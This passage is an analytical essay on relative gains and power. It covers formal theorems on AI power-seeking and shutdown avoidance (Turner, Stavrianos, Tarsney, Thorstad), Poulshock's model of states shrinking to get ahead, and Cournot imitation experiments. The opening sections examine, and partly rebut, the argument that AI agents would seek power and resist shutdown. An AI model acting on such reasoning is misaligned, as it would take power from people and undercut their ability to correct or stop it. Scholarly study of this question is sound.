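Some AI safety researchers make a similar argument about artificial agents. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system with no wish to beat anyone might still seek power. Philosophers call such a widely useful aim a convergent instrumental goal. But the agent would care how its power compares with that of other agents only if their power got in its way.

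Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project under the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, tried to make that link precise. POWER is the best reward an agent could expect to obtain, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose a cook is equally likely to want soup, bread or cake, but her kitchen is equipped only for soup and bread. If getting the dish she wants is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, her POWER is two thirds. When several agents interact, we calculate one agent's POWER by holding the others' behaviour fixed and averaging the reward it could expect from its best response for each possible goal.

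Stavrianos then considered constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. He proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two totals are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is making its best response to the others.

For example, two players each show a coin, and A wins a dollar if the coins match while B wins it if they differ. If A always shows heads and B always shows tails, B wins every time. But A could win every time by switching to tails, so each player has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2. If A starts choosing at random, B can't expect more than 50 cents, so its POWER falls to 0.5, while A's stays at 1 because B is still predictable. Once B also chooses at random, both have a POWER of 0.5, and the sum is 1. As each player stops making mistakes, the other has less to exploit. Stavrianos concluded that as agents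 become more capable, one agent's gain in power will tend to be another's loss.

One reader objected that this was obvious. Turner answered that he had at first expected the sum of POWER to be constant whatever the players did, so the theorem had surprised him. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the conflict of interest that a theory of relative gains needs to explain. In a constant-sum game between two players with total K, the rival's payoff y is K − x, so

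U = x − r(K − x) = (1 + r)x − rK

An agent with any r above −1 will make the same choices, because it always does best by maximising x. Any dollar it loses goes to its rival, so it can never give up a dollar to cost the rival three. So we can't learn from the theorem whether an agent would make that sacrifice.

Stavrianos described constant-sum games as one extreme and games between players with the same goals as the other, and hoped to measure what happens in between. The bakers, A and B, and most real rivals fall between these extremes. According to a note on a later copy of Stavrianos's post, the post treats reward functions as though they specified an AI system's goals, which is a misconception about how training works.

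Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyzes power without assuming that agents are in conflict. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict which option such an agent is likely to choose.

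His proof compares two options. With four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one and gives the other three equal chances. The second raises one outcome's chance to a half and leaves the others with a sixth each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, which guarantees a good result, to the second, which gives a five-sixths chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a half chance of getting that outcome instead of a third. We can't say which option an agent is more likely to take without knowing something about its goals.

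Tarsney therefore thinks that arguments about power-seeking are most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required too great a sacrifice. In a world of many powers, where even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power, we can infer less about what an agent will do from the usefulness of power. The same is true of states. B attacks because the winner takes everything, and it would be less tempted if other states were ready to stop it from keeping what it won.

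A person can gain power, in Tarsney's sense, without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that they will accept any toppings one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't defer, one of them can be sure of getting her way only if the others can't stop her, so seeking power means, at least to some extent, reducing theirs. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others becomes a convergent instrumental goal.

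Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he objects that people move too quickly from claiming that power would help an agent to claiming that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that seeks some power need not seek enough to disempower humanity.

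Thorstad's main target is a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They considered every way of shuffling an agent's rewards among the situations it could reach, and showed that under most of them the agent does best by moving to where more options remain. An AI system that has shut down has no options left, so under most of them it also does best by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that this depends on how we count options. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland", which the agent can never leave and where it can do many harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would go there. If we answer that a sensible agent would see these activities as much alike, then we can't use a count of options alone to show that it would resist shutdown either.

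Thorstad also denies that an agent could easily have had a shuffled version of its values. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, and he argues that this is not just an accident of his upbringing. This is a fair objection to counting all shuffles equally. He is less convincing when he suggests that capable AI systems will learn good values in much the same way. Part of his evidence is GPT-4o's answer, when he asked, that it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own.

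Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. Thorstad cites a reason to doubt this from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Similarly, when war costs 3, B gains 6 by trading with A and would lose by trying to conquer it.

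## Poulshock's model of power: shrinking to get ahead

In Powell's model, states want only to grow, and they turn down growth when it would expose them to attack. Michael Poulshock, of Drexel University's law school, instead assumes in *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) that an agent wants more power for itself and also wants everyone else to have less. These two wants can conflict, and an agent may then welcome a war that destroys a third of its power, because its rival loses even more. Poulshock mainly had states in mind, but he thinks the same equations could apply to street gangs or to players of a survival game.

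### How power moves

Each agent has a size, s, which is the amount of power it holds. An agent dies when its size falls to zero. Poulshock defines power as the ability to raise or lower the power of others. This definition is deliberately circular and covers money, soldiers and friends.

Each agent also has a tactic, which is the way it divides its power between itself, helping others and attacking them. Helping includes trade, military alliances and disaster relief, while attacking includes anything from a siege to terrorism. A rule that Poulshock calls the law of motion then gives each agent's size in the next step:

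new size = power kept + β × help received − μ × attacks received

He sets β at 2 and μ at 3. An agent that spends one unit of power helping another therefore gives it 2, so two agents that each spend a unit helping the other both grow by one. An agent that spends one unit attacking destroys 3, the same ratio as in Watson and colleagues' online game. Each agent can spend at most 10% of its power per step. Poulshock postulates that unused power decays, but he sets the decay to zero in his simulations, so an agent that interacts with nobody stays the same size.

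### What the agents want

An agent's utility at any moment is

u = s_i^α / Σ s_j²

where s_i is its own size and Σ s_j² is the sum of the squares of every agent's size, its own included. The exponent α, or alpha, sets the balance between relative and absolute power. It is easier to see how if we split the formula in two:

u = (s_i² / Σ s_j²) × s_i^(α − 2)

The first part is the agent's share of the squared sizes, which depends only on relative power. The second part depends only on the agent's own size, and it matters more as alpha rises. If every agent doubles in size, the shares don't change and the second part is multiplied by 2^(α − 2). At an alpha of 3, this doubles everyone's utility. At 2.25, the value Poulshock uses, utility rises by only 19%. At 2, it doesn't rise at all, so agents gain nothing when they all grow at the same rate.

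Because the formula squares the sizes, an agent would rather face several small rivals than one large one. An agent of size 5 has a utility of 1.25 against five rivals of size 1 and 0.75 against a single rival of size 5. Its share of all power is one half in both cases, so an agent that only maximised its share, as Mearsheimer thinks great powers do, would be indifferent between them.

To translate alpha into the relative weight r, we can ask how much of its own power an agent would give up to remove a small unit of its only rival's. If the agent has x and the rival has y, the answer is

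r = 2xy / ((α − 2)x² + αy²)

At an alpha of 2 this reduces to x/y, the amount of its own power that a share-maximiser will give up to destroy one unit of a rival's. Between agents of equal size, the amount is 1/(α − 1), or 0.8 at an alpha of 2.25 and 0.5 at an alpha of 3. An agent with an alpha of 3 cares more about absolute power than an agent with an alpha of 2 does, but it would still give up half a unit to destroy one unit of an equal's power.

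### A war that pays

Suppose that one agent has 10 and the other 8, and that each spends either a tenth of its power or nothing. With alpha at 2.25, one step leads to the following results:

| | Leader's size | Rival's size | Leader's utility | Rival's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 10 | 8 | 1.084 | 0.656 |
| Leader attacks, rival does nothing | 9 | 5 | 1.324 | 0.353 |
| Mutual war | 6.6 | 4.2 | 1.141 | 0.413 |
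| Mutual help | 10.6 | 9.2 | 1.029 | 0.748 |

In the mutual war, the leader spends 1 and the rival's attack destroys another 2.4, so the leader loses about a third of its power. Its utility still rises because the rival loses almost half. The leader's lead grows from 2 to 2.4, and its share of all power rises from 56% to 61%. If its utility were x − r·y, it would need an r of at least about 0.9 to gain from this war, since it gives up 3.4 to destroy 3.8. The formula above gives an r of about 0.95 at these sizes, which is above that threshold.

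The leader also refuses mutual help, which would make it grow by 0.6 but the rival by 1.2. Mutual help is the best outcome in the table for the rival, which has an r of only 0.66 because it is behind.

The leader refuses largely because, when each agent spends a tenth of its power, the larger one gives more than it gets. If each gave 0.8, both would grow by 0.8 and the leader would accept, though its utility would rise only to 1.09. If the leader gave 0.5 and received the rival's 0.8, it would end up with 11.1 against the rival's 8.2, and its utility would be 1.18. Poulshock finds the same preference in larger groups, where a patient agent would ideally have everyone else help it while it gives back somewhat less. He compares this arrangement to an empire and its tributary states.

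How the leader ranks the outcomes depends on alpha. It prefers mutual war to no contact only if alpha is below about 2.37, and mutual help on the original terms to no contact only if alpha is above about 3.15. Poulshock (2017), in *An Abstract Model of Historical Processes*, an earlier version of the theory, confined alpha to values between 2 and 3, so this leader would never choose mutual help over no contact in that range. But an unanswered attack benefits the leader at any alpha below about 4.1. A leader with an alpha of 2.8, for example, would attack a rival that couldn't retaliate, and holds off only because this one can.

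The leader's gain from war also depends on the rival's size, and disappears once the rival has about 8.7. Against a rival of 9 instead of 8, mutual war would leave the agents with 6.3 and 5.1, and the leader's utility would fall from 0.98 to 0.96. Similarly, when Poulshock modelled two great powers with their allies, he found that the slightly larger one could gain by starting a fight, but if the two were roughly equal, both did better by cooperating.

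Poulshock leaves two-agent cases out of his paper because he considers them similar to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this two-agent case, however, the leader prefers mutual war to mutual help over a single step, so the single-step game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. That preference depends on how far ahead the leader looks.

### PrinceRank

To account for the future, Poulshock adds up an agent's utility over all later steps and gives less weight to the more distant ones:

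U = (1 − δ) Σ δ^t u(t)

Here t is the step number, starting from 1, and δ is the agent's patience, which Poulshock sets at 0.9. He calls the result PrinceRank, a joking reference to Machiavelli. It assumes that every agent, including the one doing the calculation, will keep its current tactic forever. Poulshock calls this assumption implausible and the measure naive.

For the leader with 10, PrinceRank moves mutual help from last place to first. Help is worth 1.05, war 1.02 and no contact 0.98. The two agents that help each other soon grow by about 10% per step, and even at an alpha of 2.25 this growth eventually outweighs the rival's catching up. At a patience of 0.8, the order is the same as it was after one step, with war at 0.99, no contact at 0.87 and help at 0.83.

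The patient leader's preference for peace depends partly on the assumption that tactics never change. In the war, the rival dies in the fourth step, when the leader has 3.24, but the leader keeps using a tenth of its power to attack the dead rival, so its power slowly dwindles. If it stopped attacking and kept its 3.24, the war would be worth 1.19, which is more than mutual help. A patient leader that could foresee its victory would therefore fight, although it would end up with less than a third of the power it started with.

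### Rivals who fight, rebels who shrink and smaller agents who unite

Poulshock mostly applied PrinceRank to groups of three or more. In one exercise, he took three agents of equal size and ranked all 18 patterns of help, attack and neutrality that differ from the first agent's point of view. The first agent most preferred that the other two fight each other while it did nothing. If all three start with 10, the two that fight fall to 6 after one step and 3.6 after two. The bystander's utility rises from 0.59 to 1.03 and then 1.41, although its size stays at 10. Some realists call this strategy bloodletting. It is not spite, because the bystander gives up nothing, but an agent that cared only about its own size would have no reason to prefer the fight to all three staying neutral.

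In a second exercise, Poulshock models a rebellion in which all the other agents in a group attack the powerful agent at its centre. Once they have destroyed it and formed a new hierarchy, every rebel has a higher PrinceRank than before, even though each is smaller. For example, suppose an agent with power 10 faces four agents with power 4, and nobody helps anybody. All four attack the large agent, which divides its own attacks equally among them. It shrinks to 4.2, then to 0.36, and then dies. The rebels are left with 2 each, half their original power, but each one's utility has risen from 0.14 to 0.30 because the sum of squares no longer includes the large agent's 100 (10 squared).

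The rebels depend heavily on one another. If one of the four stays out of the fight and the giant ignores it, the other three still win, but they end up with 1.17 each and face a neighbour that still has 4. Their utility falls to 0.07, half of what it was under the giant, while the neighbour's rises to 1.13. Poulshock likewise found that agents who stay out gain from a partial rebellion, and that each rebel does better as more join. In his example, rebelling generally lowered an agent's PrinceRank, and only the largest of the rebels preferred a full rebellion to the old order. The others gained in the end, but PrinceRank didn't predict this because it left out the new hierarchy they would form after the war.

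He also found that smaller agents have more reason to cooperate when a large one is nearby. An alliance multiplied the partners' PrinceRank by 2.7 among equals and by 4.7 when a more powerful agent was present. When the outsider was attacking them, the factors were 1.4 if it was their equal and 1.8 if it was larger. An ally's growth hurts less when somebody else is much bigger. Suppose two agents of size 4 both double. If a third agent also has size 4, the sum of squares triples from 48 to 144, which cancels much of the benefit. If the third has size 20, the sum rises only from 432 to 528. The partners' utility grows by a factor of 1.6 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. In terms of r, each partner dislikes the other's growth less, although alpha has not changed.

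### What the results rest on

These patterns resemble things that states have done, partly because Poulshock set up the model to produce them. He writes that he chose the values of its six parameters because "they seemed to give rise to the desired behavior". In the exercise with three agents, he reports that changing the parameters reordered much of the list but tended to leave the best and worst patterns near the top and bottom. This makes the results more trustworthy for extreme cases, such as being attacked by two allies at once, than for whether a leader will fight, trade with or ignore a rival of 8, because a small change in alpha or patience changes that answer.

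A larger problem is that the model leaves out countermoves. Poulshock says that agents should choose their tactics in response to everyone's sizes and tactics, but he gives no rule for how. He relies on rules of thumb: an agent that is attacked hits back, help lasts only if it is returned, and war needs only one willing party while cooperation needs two. The gap matters in his own account of how wars spread. Two small states, each backed by a great power, start fighting. One great power gains by defending its client, and once it does, the other gains by joining in. By the end, most of these states probably have a lower PrinceRank than before the war. A great power that could see three moves ahead might have restrained its client at the start.

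The agents also have full information about one another's sizes and tactics, so they can't bluff or misjudge a rival. The leader with 10 gains from a war if its rival has 8 and loses if its rival has 9. A government can easily misjudge a rival's strength by that much, and the rival has good reason to exaggerate its strength.

Above all, Poulshock's results can't be evidence that states want weak rivals, because he assumes that wish as one of his postulates. He says agents pursue power for security, which would make their concern for standing instrumental, but in the equations it behaves like an intrinsic one. If war between the two agents became impossible, the leader with 10 would still turn down mutual help over a single step, because its utility doesn't include the threat of attack. One of Powell's states would accept the help as soon as the losses from war outweighed the gains.

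### Other versions, from 2017 to 2026

The 2017 paper already includes the idea that agents who want to dominate "may have to shrink by causing others to shrink even more". Its utility function has the same form, but the exponent is 2.5, which makes the second part the square root of the agent's size. Poulshock's reason for the square root is that an extra unit of power is worth more to a small agent than to a large one. With this exponent, the leader with 10 has lower utility after a mutual war with the rival with 8 (1.83) than with no contact (1.93), so the two versions give opposite results when an agent shrinks to get ahead.

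The earlier version modelled countermoves in more depth. Poulshock generated random sequences of future tactics and discarded any that left some agent worse off than the minimum it could guarantee itself on the next move. He used the remaining sequences to estimate how likely each next step was. He also assumed social inertia, which makes drastic policy changes unlikely, because trade agreements, peace talks and even divorces take time. This method requires a great deal of computing as the number of agents grows. PrinceRank is much simpler, but its agents cannot anticipate each other.

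In *National Power as Network Flow*, Poulshock (2022) tried to measure the law of motion in the real world. He used national wealth as a proxy for power, trade as a proxy for help, and military spending as a proxy for attacks, with data on 193 countries from 1995 to 2020. He estimated that a unit of trade gives the partner 1.392 units and that wealth a country keeps to itself grows by 2.5% a year. To estimate the effect of attacks, he compared ten countries' military spending during civil wars with the wealth they lost. On average, each unit spent destroyed about 27 units, which he rounded to 30.

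To illustrate his model, Poulshock projected the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He assumed that Russia would spend $100 billion on the war and lose a fifth of its trade, while Ukraine would spend $25 billion, receive $20 billion in aid and lose half of its trade. In this projection, Ukraine's power fell to about 40% of its pre-war level and Russia's stayed about the same, so Russia gave up the growth it would otherwise have had. The projection doesn't explain why Russia attacked. The 2022 paper has no utility function, and Poulshock says that it does not try to predict what states will do.

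We can apply the measured multiplier to the earlier example, ignoring ordinary growth. If the agents with 10 and 8 each spend 1% of their wealth attacking the other, they end up with 7.5 and 4.92. At an alpha of 2.25, the leader's utility rises from 1.08 to 1.16, and the war benefits the leader at any alpha below about 2.48. But the multiplier is very uncertain. Poulshock remarks that an error by a factor of 5 would hardly affect his simulations, since wars between states are rare, but it would matter a lot to a state deciding whether to start one. With a multiplier of 6, this war would barely benefit the leader, and with one of 150 both agents would die. Poulshock has not estimated alpha, so we can't say whether a real state would give up wealth to get ahead in this way.

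Since 2025, Poulshock has presented the ideas as Power Structure Theory. According to The Trebuchet's *The Math of Power Structures*, a summary of one of his essays, the theory keeps the law of motion, the utility function and PrinceRank, and alpha still ranges from near 2 for relative power to near 3 for absolute power. In the summary's example, an agent attacks a rival to stop it from growing stronger later, even though the attack brings no immediate gain.

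In a 2026 essay, Poulshock asks how strong the incentive to attack is, having previously asked only whether it exists. According to The Trebuchet's *Rethinking Conflict*, a dominant agent has most to gain from attacking when its rival has about 40% of its power. Such a rival is large enough to be a threat but too small to make the leader lose much in a war. The leader's r has a similar peak in the 2019 utility function. At an alpha of 2.25, it peaks at 1.33 when the rival is a third of the leader's size. These results conflict with Lieshout and Organski's view that rivalry is sharpest between equals. The Trebuchet's summary suggests that the theory can reconcile that kind of view with the opposite one, that balance keeps the peace, but a war between near-equals is hard to explain if the incentive to attack is greatest when the rival has 40% of the leader's power.

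The 2026 essay also argues that a third strong power makes the two leading ones less likely to fight. The example with 10 and 8 is consistent with this. If a third agent with 8 stands by while the other two go to war, the leader's utility drops from 0.78 to 0.56, because it has weakened its rival but fallen behind the bystander.

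## Firms that copy the winner: how competition selects for relative gains

Poulshock's agents shrink to get ahead because he assumes they want weak rivals. Firms that want only profit can end up doing the same thing if they learn by copying whichever firm earned the most.

Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 120 minus their total output. This is a Cournot market, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed this kind of competition in 1838. If both firms produce 40, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so this is the Nash equilibrium.

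Suppose one firm raises its output from 40 to 60, perhaps by mistake. The price falls to 20, so the firm earns 1,200 and its rival earns 800. Its own profit has fallen by 400 and its rival's by 800. By the rule c < r·d, only an agent with r above one half would do this on purpose. But a manager who compares last year's results sees only that the firm producing 60 earned more than the firm producing 40. If the rival copies it, the price falls to zero and both earn nothing.

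Once both firms produce 60, copying the more profitable firm can't bring output back down. If one cuts to 50, the price rises to 10 and it earns 500, but its rival earns 600, so it copies the rival and returns to 60. Each would earn 1,800 if both produced 30, but if both were at 40 and one cut to 30, it would earn 1,500 and its rival 2,000.

*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997), by the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo, models a market with any number of identical firms. Each firm copies the output that earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally one tries an output at random. Vega-Redondo proved that as these experiments become rarer, the price almost always equals the cost of making one more unit. All the firms sell at the same price, so when the price is above that cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most, and the others copy it and output rises. When the price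 is below cost, the smallest firm loses the least, so the others copy it and output falls.

Buyers gain from this. In the example, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay rises by 4,000, from 3,200 to 7,200, while the firms lose 3,200. In other settings, no group benefits in this way. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends the result to a wider class of games, including shared resources such as fisheries. As long as fishing is profitable, the boat that catches the most earns the most, even if it leaves fewer fish for everyone, and the other boats learn to overfish by copying it.

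### Why the effect fades in large populations

Milton Friedman conjectured that we can treat firms as profit-maximisers because those are the firms that survive. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that profit-maximisers aren't generally the best survivors when firms are large enough to affect the price. A firm that gives up profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it may lower its rivals' chances even more. For example, suppose two firms share a market and any firm earning less than 1,000 goes bankrupt. Both survive if each produces 40 units, but if one raises its output to 60, it earns 1,200 and survives while its rival fails. The surviving firm then has the market to itself and earns 3,600.

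Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a mutant using a different strategy does worse than the rest. John Maynard Smith's standard version assumes an infinite population, where the harm a mutant does to its neighbours doesn't affect the average payoff. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) generalised the concept to finite populations, where that harm lowers the average.

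To see how much the size of the population matters, suppose that N firms compete in separate pairs. A firm that gives up c to take d from its own rival lowers the average profit of the other N − 1 firms by d/(N − 1). It therefore gains on the average firm when

c < d/(N − 1)

This is the rule c < r·d with r equal to 1/(N − 1). Selection favours firms that act as if they had this r, whatever their managers want. Two firms with the same r each produce 120/(3 − r) in this market, so the stable output is 60 with two firms in the population, 45 with four and about 40.1 with a hundred. In the population of a hundred, a firm that moved from 40 to 60 would still beat its own rival, but the 98 firms in other markets would still earn 1,600 each, and firms would copy them instead.

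This argument depends on the harm falling on one rival among many. If all the firms sell in the same market, extra output hurts them all, and copying the highest earner still drives the price down to cost. The firms have less profit to lose, though, because eleven profit-seeking firms would already have brought the price down to 10.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton had arrived at the same fraction in 1970. Under his rule, natural selection favours a trait when −C + R·B is above zero, where C is the fitness the actor loses, B is the fitness the recipient gains and R is how closely related they are. A harmful trait makes B negative, so if it also reduces the actor's own fitness, it can spread only when R is negative too, meaning that the victim is less similar to the actor than average. Hamilton pointed out that the actor is perfectly similar to itself, so including it in the average puts everybody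 else slightly below average. In a population of N, their relatedness to the actor is −1/(N − 1). A trait that does harm d is therefore favoured when C is less than d/(N − 1), the same condition as before.

In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) accept the arithmetic but argue that such harm is selfish. An animal that harms its neighbours at random leaves its own offspring with less competition, so it ends up with more surviving offspring. They say this benefit belongs in C. When they reanalysed a model of "super-territories", in which animals hold more land than they need, they found the same best territory size as the original researchers, inversely proportional to the population, but no cost to the animal's overall reproduction. On their account, true spite requires an animal to direct harm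 at those less related to it. By the same reasoning, if only the higher earner will survive, the firm that produces 60 gives up profit but does not reduce its chance of survival.

Conditions other than a small population may also favour harming others. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* models individuals that harm themselves now to spoil the environment for later generations, without targeting particular victims. This behaviour can evolve even in local populations of 50.

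### Imitation in the laboratory

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, tested whether people copy the highest earner in this way. They put 120 participants, mostly students, into markets of four firms for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output would be 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 if the price fell to cost. The five versions of the experiment differed in what participants knew:

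| What participants knew about the market | What they saw of their rivals | Average total output after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Total output only | 84.3 |
| Everything | Each rival's output and profit | 90.7 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 102.1 |
| A few general facts | Each rival's output and profit | 105.1 |
| Nothing | Each rival's output and profit | 146.7 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the information participants had about individual rivals. That information was no use to a participant who wanted to maximise profit, but it raised output from 84.3 to 90.7. At those averages, the four firms' joint profit would fall from about 1,240 to about 750. The last row is weaker evidence for imitation because output was far above the competitive level, participants lost money in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspect that some didn't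 understand the situation.

Most participants were not pure imitators. Of the 24 in the second row, 16 tended to move towards the most profitable reply to their rivals' output, and only 6 towards the output of the highest earner. Some may also have raised their output out of envy. Participants knew how the market worked, so anyone who saw a rival earning more knew that producing more could reduce that rival's profit.

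Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, largely removed that possibility by not telling participants how their payoffs depended on anyone's choices. In each of 60 rounds, the 162 participants chose one of five letters, which stood for outputs from 20 to 40 in a market of three firms. The Nash equilibrium was 30 each, and the price reached zero at 40 each. Participants who saw the results of their two competitors produced 32.96 on average. Those who saw only the results of people in the same role in other markets produced 30.32, and those who saw both groups' results produced 31.71.

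A theory of imitation predicts this ordering. People who look at their own market see that the largest producer earned the most, while those who look at other markets see that people who overproduced earned less than people who didn't. But the effect was much smaller than pure imitation would have produced. In simulations where players copied the highest earner four times out of five and otherwise chose at random, those who saw their competitors averaged 37.7. Only about a tenth of the real participants were nearly pure imitators, meaning that more than 80% of their choices fit the rule.

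Participants also copied the highest earner more often when they could see their direct competitors than when they could see people in the same role elsewhere. This is odd, because people in the same role were safer to copy, while competitors might have had different payoffs. Apesteguia and colleagues leave the reason open, but people may find it harder to ignore somebody who is beating them.

Vega-Redondo's theorem is also fragile. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, show that it fails if one firm has even a slight advantage in fixed costs. Suppose three firms produce 40 each at a price of zero, and one of them receives a bonus of 50. If that firm cuts its output to 39, the price rises to 1 and it takes in 89, while the others earn 40. The others credit its success to the smaller output and copy it, so output can drift down. In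 simulations, this raised profits by more than 35%. But when the researchers secretly gave one firm in each market such a bonus, average output was no lower, at 34.7 against 34.1 in markets without the bonus. Excluding the bonus, profits in both kinds of market were about 40% below the Nash level.

All of these experiments lasted 60 rounds or fewer. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, with 72 participants in markets of two or three firms. Participants again saw their rivals' results but didn't know the payoff rule. In the two-firm markets, the price would fall to cost if each firm produced 6, the Nash equilibrium was 3, and joint profit was highest at 0.1, the lowest output allowed. Median output was 4.54 over the first 50 rounds but 0.28 over the last 400, when median profit was 68.5 out of a possible 69. Output also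 fell in the three-firm markets, but more slowly and less completely.

The participants had stopped copying the highest earner and started matching the others' average output. They had not learned how to maximise profit against a given rival, as their answers to a paid quiz afterwards confirmed. Matching makes overproduction pointless, because rivals raise their own output the next round and soon wipe out the gain. It also allows forgiveness, because rivals match cuts too. Participants also tended to keep changing their output in whichever direction had last raised their profit, which is downward when everyone moves together.

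Collusion is harder with more firms. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) again ran 1,200 rounds in a follow-up with the same main title, *From Imitation to Collusion*, using six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets. Three of the two-firm markets sustained the output that maximised joint profit, and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. No four-firm market colluded permanently, and their average output over the last 400 rounds was still 22.2 per firm, above the Nash level of 19.8.

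### Committing to beat a rival

In the two-firm example, the firm that moved to 60 lost 400 because its rival went on producing 40. The move would have raised its profit if the rival had known about it in advance and cut its own output. One of Huck and colleagues' participants seems to have discovered something similar. She occasionally raised her output to 100, enough to push the price to zero, and then collected almost a monopolist's profit once the others had reduced theirs.

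A visible commitment to getting ahead can have the same effect. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first firm's lead in profit is

(q₁ − q₂)(120 − q₁ − q₂) = (120q₁ − q₁²) − (120q₂ − q₂²)

The first firm controls only the first bracket, which is largest when q₁ is 60, whatever the rival does. A firm with r = 1 will therefore always produce 60. A rival that wants profit does best by producing 30, which brings the price to 30. The committed firm earns 1,800 and its rival 900. By caring only about its lead, the firm earns 200 more than it would have by seeking profit. If both firms commit, both produce 60 and earn nothing.

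An owner who wants profit can make this commitment by hiring a manager who wants something else, as John Vickers argued in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985). In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied owners who pay managers for a mix of profit and sales. When firms compete by choosing quantities, each owner rewards sales to make the manager more aggressive, and both firms make less profit than if neither had done so. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners prefer managers who are less aggressive than a profit-maximiser, because a rival that expects a high price will raise its own.

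The best r for an owner to choose depends on the rival's manager. If the rival's manager has an r of zero, the best choice is 1. If the rival's manager has an r of 1, the best choice is zero, which earns 900, while matching the rival's r earns nothing. The only r that is the best reply to itself is one third. Both firms then produce 45 and earn 1,350, which is 250 less than if both had hired managers who wanted only profit. Unequal pairs can also be stable. For example, when one manager has an r of one half and the other has an r of one fifth, their firms earn 1,500 and 1,200. In every stable pair, the price is 30 and the firms earn 2,700 between them instead of 3,200, so the more aggressive firm gains only at the other's expense.

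The commitment also has to be hard to undo. Once the rival has settled on 30, the aggressive firm could earn 2,025 by producing 45 instead of 60. An owner who can quietly tell the manager to produce less will be tempted to, and a rival that suspects this has no reason to cut back to 30.

### Which preferences survive

Evolution could take the place of the owner. In the indirect approach, agents act on their preferences, and selection favors the preferences that bring higher material payoffs. Suppose firms from a large population meet in pairs, can see each other's r and multiply in proportion to their profits. If everyone else has an r of zero, a newcomer with an r of 1 earns 1,800 while the others earn 1,600, so it spreads. If everyone else has an r of 1, a newcomer with an r of zero earns 900 while the others earn nothing, so it spreads too. If everyone else has an r of one third, they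 earn 1,350, while a newcomer earns 1,296 with an r of zero and 1,200 with an r of 1, so neither newcomer spreads.

A concern for standing can evolve even in a large population, where Schaffer's effect has almost vanished, because it changes how others behave. *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, by Possajennikov, finds that spiteful preferences are stable in a large set of games with payoffs of this general kind. Selection can also favour goodwill. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reports that Bester and Güth found altruism to be stable in a simple model where each agent's actions help the other, and that Bolle and Possajennikov later extended the model to show that spite can be stable where agents' actions hurt each other. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalised the point in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007),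 which shows that in almost every game an agent can gain from some distortion of its goals because of how others respond to it.

Imitators can gain this advantage without having that goal. A firm that copies the highest earner will keep producing 60 if its rival is a profit-seeker producing 30, because it already earns more than the rival. The slides *Imitation Dynamics in Cournot Games with Heterogenous Players* cite a 2009 paper in which Schipper found that imitators end up better off than firms that choose their most profitable reply when a market contains both.

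The advantage of caring about a lead disappears if rivals can't see the preference. A profit-seeker that expects an ordinary rival will produce 40. A firm with a hidden r of 1 will still produce 60, so it earns 1,200 instead of the 1,600 it would earn by producing 40. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a general version of this result in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). When agents can't observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. In this example, that means each firm produces 40. Possajennikov likewise finds that only selfish preferences are stable when agents lack this information.

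Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that other preferences can displace spite when preferences are perfectly visible and evolution can produce any preference, not only different values of r. For example, a mutant might act like everybody else, with an r of one third, unless it meets another mutant, in which case both produce 30. It would earn 1,350 against the others and 1,800 against its own kind, so it would spread. Possajennikov's result therefore depends on limiting which preferences can arise. It seems most applicable to agents that can recognise aggression in others but can't reliably recognise a partner who would cooperate with them.

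### Market share against profit

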